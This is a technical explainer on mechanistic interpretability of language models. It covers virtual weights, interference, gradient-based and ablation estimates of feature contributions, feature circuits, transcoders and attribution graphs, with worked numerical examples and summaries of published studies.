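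If the pattern is held fixed at its values on the actual input, this route is linear too. Let a be the attention weight that the reader's position gives to the feature's position. Through one head, feature s contributes

fₛ × a × ((dₛ W_OV) · eₜ)

to the reader's pre-activation, with a fixed scale for each normalization along the way. The last factor is again a virtual weight that depends only on the model and the features. The activation and the attention weight both depend on the input.

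Suppose feature 1 has an activation of 2 at an earlier position, the head gives that position an attention weight of 0.25, and W_OV turns the feature's direction (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of (0.5, −0.5) with e = (0.8, −0.6) is 0.7, so the contribution is 2 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the attention weight were 0.5, the contribution would be 0.7, even with the same feature activation and model parameters.

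When several layers separate the feature from the reader, the feature's vector can pass through a head in some layers and stay in the stream in others. Each route multiplies the vector by the W_OV matrices and attention weights along it, and the total direct contribution is the sum over all routes. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each layer and 2,197 combinations across three layers, before counting positions. Ameisen and colleagues computed the exact sum over the linear routes without listing them. They ran the gradient calculation backwards from the reader and blocked gradients at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators, so that only the linear routes remained.

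Looking at only one of these routes can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a transcoder feature that activates strongly only on newlines, mostly within repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive virtual weights on the direct route come from position embeddings, but position information also arrives through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect. Across 271 stretches of text, the slope between the two position inputs was −0.993, and their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. The direct weights alone would seem to suggest that the feature responds to a token's position.

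The useful direct weights were the negative ones from whitespace tokens other than newlines. Attention brings in similar evidence of code at newlines and at other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature from activating strongly at the other whitespace. The newline token has only a weak positive weight.

### Large weights between features that never meet

Interference makes some logit weights misleading, and it also affects the virtual weights between features. In the worked example, three features share two dimensions. A reader with e = (1, 0) responds perfectly to feature 1, but it also has a virtual weight of 0.6 from feature 3, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8). If feature 3 is never active on inputs where this reader matters, the connection does no harm, and training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

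Ameisen and colleagues found many such connections. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

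That result suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since the features might be active together on text outside the sample. The test is even weaker for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be why the second feature stays inactive.

Turner and colleagues' one-layer model provides more direct evidence, because they could measure how single weights affected the model's loss. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the next-token logits raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. They also expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least estimated effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing the same number of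 weights but choosing the smallest ones raised the loss much more, so size is a poor guide to which connections matter.

On a single input, much of this interference disappears, because a virtual weight of any size contributes nothing when its source feature is inactive. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying single prompts.

The filter is incomplete, however, because an interference weight between two features still adds to the pre-activation when both happen to be active. That contribution is arithmetically correct, but it may reflect the crowding of features in the stream more than anything useful the model learned.

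To describe connections across many inputs, researchers can average the contributions. Ameisen and colleagues used two averages, where V is the virtual weight from s to t and E is the average over tokens:

expected attribution = V × E[fₛ, counted only where t is active]

target-weighted attribution = V × E[fₛ fₜ] / E[fₜ]

The second method gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have mixed meanings. Sorting the game feature's connections this way brought many more interpretable ones to the top. It also promoted some extremely small virtual weights because the features often occurred together. The method handles inhibition poorly, since a successful inhibitor is rarely active when its target is.

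Restricting the comparison to one task can also work. Ameisen and colleagues took features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems and examined the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features for a number ending in 5 received input from features for adding digits such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8.

### Describing features from weights alone

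*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, first published January 2026) tests how much can be learned about a feature from the weights, without any example text. Liu and Deng compared each feature with four parts of the model. Comparing the encoder direction with the token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature, and comparing the decoder direction with the unembedding shows which next tokens it promotes. The other two comparisons multiply the decoder direction by the query and key matrices of each head in the next layer, which together determine the attention pattern.

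For a head h, the attention score between feature i on the query side and feature j on the key side is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d_head

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the two features' decoder directions after normalization and multiplication by the query and key matrices, and d_head is the number of dimensions the head uses. On an actual input, both features' activations would multiply this score. Liu and Deng instead left activations out and applied softmax across the whole set of features, as if each feature could attend to every other one.

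They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest targets received more than 95% of this simulated attention. A key hub is a feature that receives an average of more than 25% from its ten strongest queries in at least one head. A separate test counted features whose promoted tokens formed a coherent group, judged by similar spelling, similar embeddings and a concentrated effect on few tokens. The average shares across layers were:

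| Model | Coherent promoted tokens | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.0% | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.6% | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Lowering the query threshold from 95% to 25% raises Llama's share from 9.8% to 28.8%, and loosening the three token criteria doubles the first figure for Gemma 2 9B. The trends across depth are more stable. In Gemma, the share of features with coherent promoted tokens is high in early layers, falls in the middle and rises again, while in Llama it starts near zero and rises to over 50%. The number of attention specialists in Gemma rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between local and full attention. Llama, which has no such alternation, doesn't show this pattern.

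Liu and Deng then removed features on the prompts where they were most active, pairing each specialist with a non-specialist matched as in their logit tests. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern by a median KL divergence of 0.010–0.246, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.00004–0.0017 for the non-specialists. The median ratio between the two within pairs ranged from 43 to 2,161.

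For key hubs, the researchers measured the average attention from later positions. The median changes were small in absolute terms, about 0.0001 to 0.003, partly because the average covered many positions, but they were typically 9 to 37 times those of the controls. Differences in activation may again explain part of the gap, but they alone would not easily explain ratios in the hundreds.

The method has limits as a description of a single input. It scores each feature against the other 16,383 in Gemma 2 9B's SAE, or the other 32,767 in Llama's, even though only a small fraction would be active at once. Llama's larger set of features may partly explain its low shares. If an SAE splits one concept between two features, each gets only part of the score and may miss the cutoff. The method also covers only the next layer's attention, so it misses features that later layers use.

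Normalization is another approximation, because the researchers normalized each decoder direction separately instead of using the scale of the full stream. Across 128 heads in Gemma 2 9B, scores with and without this step had average rank correlations of 0.88–0.99, depending on the layer. The step therefore barely changes the ranking of features, but this comparison doesn't test the scores against the scale on real inputs.

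The value-output formula holds the attention pattern fixed, so it omits these features' effect on where a head attends. A query specialist could therefore have a contribution near zero on an example where it determines which token the head attends to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of features.

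## How are contributions estimated when the path runs through a nonlinear layer?

A feature before an MLP has no fixed effect on a feature after it, because the strength of the connection depends on which neurons are active. Suppose feature s belongs to an SAE for the MLP's input and feature t to an SAE for its output. Leaving normalization aside, a small increase in the activation of s changes t's pre-activation at the rate

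Σₙ (dₛ · uₙ) g′(zₙ) (wₙ · eₜ)

The sum runs over the MLP's neurons. For neuron n, uₙ is the vector of input weights, wₙ is the vector the neuron adds to the output, and g′(zₙ) is the slope of the nonlinear function at the pre-activation zₙ. The two dot products depend only on weights, but the slope changes with the input. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

In an example MLP with two ReLU neurons, the two dot products multiply to 2 along the path through neuron A and to −3 along the path through neuron B.

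| Active neurons | Effect on t of a small increase in s, per unit |
|---|---|
| A and B | −1 |
| A only | 2 |
| B only | −3 |
| Neither | 0 |

The same feature raises t on some inputs and lowers it on others, even though the weights don't change, so researchers have to estimate its contribution separately for each input. The same problem arises on the longer path from a feature to the logits, which runs through every remaining layer.

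### Three estimators

As before, F is the later quantity of interest, such as a feature's activation or the difference between two logits. Besides ablation and gradient attribution, researchers often use a third method, integrated gradients:

| Method | Contribution of feature i | Cost for all active features |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | F(x) − F(x − fᵢ dᵢ) | One forward pass per feature and token position |
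| Gradient attribution | fᵢ dᵢ · ∇F(x) | One forward and one backward pass in total |
| Integrated gradients | fᵢ dᵢ · (1/N) Σₖ ∇F(xₖ) | N forward and backward passes per layer |

A forward pass runs the model, and a backward pass computes the slope of one outcome with respect to every internal value at once. Gradient attribution therefore needs only one pass in each direction. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of nearly 300 features could be active on each token, so ablating each one separately on a 20-token prompt could take almost 6,000 forward passes.

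Integrated gradients use the average slope at points xₖ on a path from a baseline, where the feature is zero, to the actual input, where it has its full activation. This average captures some of the nonlinearity that the slope at the actual input misses.

All three methods also work with a baseline other than zero. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation with its value on a second, contrasting prompt. The gradient version is attribution patching, and it multiplies the slope by the difference between the two activations:

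(fᵢ − fᵢ′) dᵢ · ∇F(x)

This takes one extra forward pass for the second prompt. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" to study how a model chooses between "is" and "are". A feature with the same activation on both prompts gets a contribution of zero, so the contrast removes features that respond to teachers in general and keeps those that depend on whether the noun is singular or plural.

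### Two causes that are each enough

The three methods can disagree completely. Suppose a later quantity y is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1:

y = min(1, z₁ + z₂)

If z₁ and z₂ are both 1, then y is 1, and removing both inputs would bring it to 0. The inputs clearly account for all of y, but the methods divide it very differently:

| Method | Assigned to z₁ | Assigned to z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
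| Gradient attribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, scaling one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, scaling both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adding one input at a time, starting from zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The gradient is zero because the inputs sum to 2, and a small change leaves the sum above the cap of 1. Removing one input leaves a sum of 1, so y stays at 1. When both inputs grow together from zero, y has a slope of 1 with respect to each input until each reaches 0.5, and then the slope drops to zero. The average slope is 0.5, so each input gets a contribution of 0.5.

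With integrated gradients, scaling one input at a time reproduces the effect of removing that input, given enough steps, while scaling both together divides the effect of removing both between them. That division depends on the sizes of the inputs. If z₁ were 3 and z₂ were 1, their shares would be 0.75 and 0.25, even though either input alone would still reach the cap.

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient without the others. In a classic example, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so under a removal test neither rock counts as a cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that removal tests systematically miss such causes in neural networks.

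We have reason to expect something similar in networks. Many neurons in a layer feed the same later neuron, and researchers can often delete a good part of a network with little loss in performance, which suggests that its components overlap. Mueller also discusses a related case, preemption, in which one component suppresses a backup that takes over when the first is gone. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that behave this way. A removal test would find the main component but miss the backup until the main one was gone.

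Mueller suggests adding a feature where it is inactive as well as removing it where it is active, which corresponds to the last row of the table and detects both inputs. Mueller also suggests using more varied text, since two features that overlap on one topic may not overlap on another, and removing features in groups. Testing every group is impractical because 300 active features form 44,850 pairs alone, so Mueller recommends a greedy search, which builds up a group one component at a time.

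Mueller argues that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case removal tests would hide those kinds in particular. This is a reply to the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller also points out that researchers usually keep only the components above some threshold, so a small effect is treated as no effect. This answers the objection that a partial cause should still show a partial effect because effects in networks come in degrees.

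How often the problem arises is much less clear. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push a model towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each has its own measurable effect.

### Feature circuits in a small model

Marks and colleagues were early to apply these estimators to SAE features at scale. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. They treated each feature and each reconstruction error at each token position as a node in the model's computation and estimated its effect on the choice of verb.

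To calculate these slopes, Marks and colleagues rewrote each activation vector as the reconstruction from its features plus an error, which left the model's output unchanged. The error is the original vector minus the reconstruction, so if the error is allowed to vary with the features, it cancels any change they make to the reconstruction, and every feature gets a gradient of zero. They therefore held the error constant when they calculated the features' slopes.

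Marks and colleagues compared both gradient methods with exact patching on 30 sentences. The simple gradient estimate was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten steps was much more accurate there. The same passes can give the slopes of many features in one layer, but features in different layers need separate passes when one affects the other, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. This was practical in their experiments because the model was small.

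For the connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature v, they multiplied two slopes:

(slope of the outcome with respect to v) × (slope of v with respect to u) × (change in u)

The second factor acts as a virtual weight, but it is valid only at the current input. Sometimes u can also reach v through an intermediate component that has its own connections, so the method subtracts the contribution through that component to avoid counting it twice.

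Keeping only the nodes and connections with large estimated effects gives a feature circuit. To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average preference for the correct verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on the agreement tasks, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few nodes also eliminated the model's performance, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

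These figures need qualification. The circuits included error terms, each of which is a whole vector and so can carry far more information than one neuron can. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from the third layer onwards, because early features respond to specific words that might not occur in the test sentences. The circuit they examined by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The gap between features and neurons has also narrowed since then, as Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that neuron circuits in a much larger model could be about as compact as feature circuits.

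The estimates were useful in practice, however. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender and profession always matched. On balanced data, the classifier's answers agreed with profession 61.9% of the time and with gender 87.4% of the time. After a person reviewed the features with large estimated effects and removed those unrelated to profession, agreement with profession rose to 88.5% and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%.

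A circuit built around the final answer can leave out how an intermediate feature arose. In one circuit for continuing numbered lists, a feature in the fourth layer promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit had no connections into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the logits. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Each of these features had too little effect on the final answer to appear in the first circuit.

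Mueller explains this with the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not cause the survival. Similarly, a feature in a network can contribute heavily to the next layer but have little effect on the output, so the two contributions need separate calculations.

### How gradient estimates compare with ablations

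Templeton and colleagues made the comparison in a much larger model. They ablated every active feature on two prompts: the Kobe Bryant prompt and one in which a man named John says he wants to be alone and the model has to say how he feels. On these prompts, the correlation with the effect of ablation was about 0.8 for gradient attribution, as mentioned earlier, but only 0.12 for a feature's activation. On the John prompt, gradient attribution and ablation ranked the same two features highest for "sad" over "happy", one for needing to be alone and one for sadness.

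The results also depended on which alternative answer was used for comparison. When some other answers replaced "Albany", both methods picked out features for trivia questions or for geographical places in general. Templeton and colleagues suspect that these features make the model more likely to answer with a city, an effect that would cancel out in a comparison between two cities.

Two prompts are a small sample. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues ran a broader test on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one residual-stream SAE per model and eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts, then tested them on another 1,755 by ablating one feature at a time and measuring the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

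They predicted each change in two ways. One prediction was the gradient estimate. The other came from a linear regression, which measures how the answer's log-probability varies with the feature's activation across ordinary prompts. This table gives the share of nonzero effects for which each prediction had the right sign:

| Model | Gradient | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
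| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The regression did worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. They fitted the regression to the feature's activation at the last token, but many features were active only earlier in the prompt. For roughly 30–37% of the ablations in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the regression prediction was close to zero but the gradient estimate was not. A regression on activations from all positions removed most of these near-zero predictions but still overestimated the effects overall. The Llama figures are based on only 23 pairs of features and tasks.

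Guo and colleagues also tested whether the gradient predicts the size of an effect as well as its sign, by adding small multiples of a feature's decoder direction to the last position. The estimate was almost exact, with a median ratio between the actual and predicted effects of 1.000 or 1.001 in every model. When they increased the addition to the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still gave the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that activation, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most features.

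Gradient attribution was also better for choosing features. The researchers used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated them as a group on new prompts. On every task in every model, ablating the features chosen by gradient attribution had a larger average effect than ablating those chosen by correlation or regression coefficient.

### Why observation alone cannot fix the effect

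More data would not necessarily rescue the regression. Suppose two features always have equal activations on ordinary text, and a logit always equals that shared value. At least three models fit these observations perfectly:

| How the model computes the logit | Logit lost when feature 1 is 2 and is then removed |
|---|---|
| f₁ | 2 |
| f₂ | 0 |
| (f₁ + f₂) / 2 | 1 |

All correlations are the same in the three models, but removing feature 1 does not have the same effect in all of them. Telling the models apart requires changing one feature without the other or looking inside the model.

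Guo and colleagues proved a general version. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. The proof adds a linear term to the model's response. This term is zero on every observed activation and has an arbitrary slope in the direction of the intervention. The result covers rank tests and differences between group averages as well as correlations.

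In practice, almost every intervention moves in such a direction. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, answer and length, and no group in the test data had more than eleven prompts. The differences between eleven activation vectors span at most ten dimensions, out of hundreds or thousands. For interventions that added a decoder direction, the median share of the change outside the observed dimensions was close to 100%. A larger sample would cover more dimensions, but features that always occur together would still be inseparable.

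Researchers who have the model's weights can avoid the problem because a backward pass gives the slope in every direction, including directions in which activations never vary on ordinary text. In the "Turkish" example described earlier, the gradient closely predicted both the negligible effect of the top-ranked feature and the larger effect of the feature ranked 23rd.

### The same feature in different contexts

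An estimate that is accurate on one prompt may be a poor guide to the feature's effect on the next. Hoang and colleagues (July 2026) measured how much a feature's effect on the logits varies, using SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they compared the model's logits with and without it in up to 64 contexts where it was active. They patched in the SAE's reconstruction in both cases so that the reconstruction error would not affect the comparison.

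Removing the feature changes the residual stream by −fᵢ dᵢ, which always lies along the same line. If the later layers were linear, with the attention patterns and normalization scales fixed, the logits would also change in a fairly constant direction. Hoang and colleagues scaled each vector of logit changes to the same length and calculated the average similarity between pairs. A high average means that the feature shifts the logits in a consistent direction.

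That was rare. They studied two groups of features. One group supported operations on whatever the prompt contained, such as copying a word that had followed the same phrase earlier. Of 239 features selected in this group, three had a single consistent direction. The other group had a role in recalling which country a city is in, where a stable effect seems more plausible. The results for features with enough data were:

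| Type of SAE | Features tested | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

(Matryoshka SAEs are a variant in which smaller sets of features sit inside larger ones.)

The copying features still affected the model's accuracy. When the researchers removed nine TopK features together on a task that required matching words to labels, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% when they removed nine features with similar activity. A copying feature plausibly has no single direction because the word it should favour depends on the prompt, such as "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and "car" when it is "car".

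The counts come from one layer of one model and depend on the researchers' cutoffs. Many features, including 159 of the 239 in the first group, fit none of the researchers' categories. The counts are still a strong reason to calculate contributions to the logits separately for each example, because a feature's average effect, or its logit weights on the direct path, could poorly describe what it does on a given prompt.

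### Improving on the gradient

The accuracy of the gradient estimate varies widely between models and components. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with activation patching in two robot-control models. The two methods had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 the gradient estimate did not reflect the size of the effects. For some changes to the input, the underestimation got worse in later layers, whereas in Pythia-70M the estimate was inaccurate in early layers.

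*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme failure. In the test sentences, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the effects measured by activation patching was only 0.006. With the paper's own method, it was 0.956.

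The method, relevance patching, changes the slopes in the backward pass. It treats attention patterns and normalization scales as constants, as in the linear routes of the previous section. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z), and relevance patching treats this factor as a constant too. The slope through the neuron then becomes the neuron's output divided by its input, which is the average slope between zero and the actual input. In the earlier example with the cap, this ratio is 1/2, so a rule of this kind would assign 0.5 to each input with a single backward pass.

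The method takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it mostly on the outputs of whole layers, but they also used it to find SAE feature circuits for verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error. If patching changes an activation by δ, the true effect is

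∇F · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so it ignores the Hessian H, the matrix that describes how the slopes change. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patched neuron rather than from the neuron itself. The curvature of the whole path was 2–66 times that of the neuron, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

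They proposed adding the second term, which takes one more backward pass for each component. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and applied the correction at each one. The next table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
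|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, naming the recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, because the curvature at the starting point could not describe such a large change. On factual recall, no version helped much. The formula also requires a smooth model. A ReLU neuron has no curvature on either side of its threshold, so when removing a feature pushes the neuron below zero, a single correction adds nothing. Splitting the change into steps would help in that case, because the later steps would use the new slope.

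By the paper's compute figures, correcting one component this way appears to take more computation than patching it directly, which needs one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the extra computation for exact patches instead. On a single prompt, the gradient errors of many components have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all unpatched components. They use the remaining computation to patch the components with the largest estimated effects.

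With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma 2 9B by 17–26%, compared with using the same computation only on the components with the largest estimates. By learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts, Zhang and colleagues cut the error in the head's estimated average effect on factual recall by 75–79%. This larger reduction applies to averages over many prompts, where errors that vary between prompts can cancel out.

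## Can the layer be replaced by one whose feature contributions add up?

Contributions between layers are hard to calculate because they pass through the MLP's neurons, so some researchers replace the MLP with a sparse network that produces nearly the same output. Contributions between features in the new network add up exactly. But they explain the original model only if the replacement works in a similar way to the MLP.

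### Transcoders

A transcoder, unlike an SAE, predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input x. Dunefsky and colleagues used these equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z holds the feature activations. Each row of W_enc is a feature's encoder direction, and each column of W_dec is a decoder direction. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

so the transcoder has to match the MLP's output while keeping few features active.

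A transcoder, like the MLP it replaces, has a nonlinear function between two matrices. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who developed a similar method in parallel, argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that this function is acceptable in the transcoder, though an obstacle in the MLP, because sparsity gives the transcoder units that people can interpret. A path through the transcoder runs through a few active features that can be studied separately, instead of many polysemantic neurons, each with its own slope.

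For example, suppose feature s has a virtual weight of 0.3 to a later feature t and 0.5 to a transcoder feature m in a layer between them, and m has a weight of 2 to t. If m is active, raising s by one unit raises t's pre-activation by 0.3 directly and by 0.5 × 2 = 1 through m. If m is inactive and stays inactive, s adds only the 0.3. The total effect of s still depends on the input, but we can now see why, because m is either active or inactive. Each direct contribution is still an activation times a fixed virtual weight, as in the earlier formula of Dunefsky and colleagues.

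Ge and colleagues infer from the fixed weights that if a feature's main source is active on a new input, the feature will probably be active there too, unless other features now suppress it. One of their examples from GPT-2 Small is a feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of this feature's activation at the 1s, 103% at the 2, and 314% at the 3, after the inner bracket has closed. The shares exceed 100% because other contributions are negative, mainly those from a closing-bracket feature.

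Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

### Features that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often appears many times. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues describe one path with seven steps, all through Copenhagen features. Each feature did little more than pass the signal to the next.

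Their cross-layer transcoder avoids much of this repetition. A feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If xₖ is the stream at layer k, the feature activations there are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

where Eₖ contains the encoder directions. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l adds up what all features in layers 1 to l write to it:

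ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

All the layers train together. The quantity to minimize is

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where yₗ is the true MLP output, ‖Dᵢ‖ is the combined length of feature i's decoder directions, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. Multiplying by ‖Dᵢ‖ means that training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking an activation and lengthening the decoder directions to match.

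On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The average path from a token to the prediction had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer version leaves out this interaction.

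Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on their 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest version | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Training the extra decoder directions takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours.

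### Running the replacement model

The most demanding test is to replace every MLP at once and let the replacement model run by itself. At each layer, it computes the feature activations from the current stream and overwrites the MLP's output with the reconstruction. Attention works as usual.

Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on the 18-layer model with short passages from a public dataset. To leave out trivial predictions, they kept only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement's most likely token matched the original's in 50% of these cases. The figure could be quite different on unfiltered text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

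Small errors accumulate in this test because an imperfect reconstruction in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. The features in those layers were trained only on inputs from the original model, so the changed inputs are unlike their training data.

A 50% match is high for a model with none of its original MLPs, but too low for explaining individual outputs, because on many prompts the replacement would produce a different answer from the one that needs explaining.

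### The local replacement model

To get the same answer every time, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate version of the replacement for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and store its internal values. Then they make three changes:

1. They insert the transcoder features in place of the MLPs.
2. At every layer and token position, they add back the reconstruction error, which is the original MLP output minus the features' output.
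3. They fix the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their stored values.

The resulting model has exactly the same logits as the original model on that prompt. Both models start from the same token embeddings. If the stream entering a layer is the same in both, attention adds the same vector, because the resulting model uses the stored pattern and scale. The features therefore receive the same input as when the researchers measured the error, so their output plus the error equals the true MLP output. The stream entering the next layer is then also the same, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the logits.

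Nothing in this argument requires the features to be any good. Suppose the original computation is simply x², and the input on the chosen prompt is 2:

| Version | Features' output at x = 2 | Error added | Total at x = 2 | Total at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x² | | | 4 | 9 |
| One feature, with output 1.5x | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| No features at all | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three give the same output at x = 2, even the version with no features, because the error term supplies whatever is missing. Their outputs differ as soon as the input changes, since the error term stays fixed at its old value. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two respond to changes, which has to be measured by experiment.

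Because the match is exact, every part of the original output now comes from a feature, a token, an error or a constant. The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that determine whether each feature is active.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the contributions inside the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node:

- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens
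- the active features at each token position
- the reconstruction errors at each layer and position
- the most likely next tokens, up to ten, or fewer if these already cover 95% of the probability

An arrow from a feature s to a later feature or logit t has the weight

A = aₛ w

where aₛ is the activation of s. The factor w is the change in t's pre-activation (or in the logit itself) for each unit of s, counting only the linear routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. For a cross-layer feature, w adds up the effects of everything the feature writes between its own layer and t. Unlike the virtual weight of the direct route, w includes attention weights and normalization scales, so it belongs to one prompt. Tokens and errors have arrows too, calculated from their whole vectors instead of an activation.

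Because all these routes are linear, the arrows into a feature add up to its pre-activation:

hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

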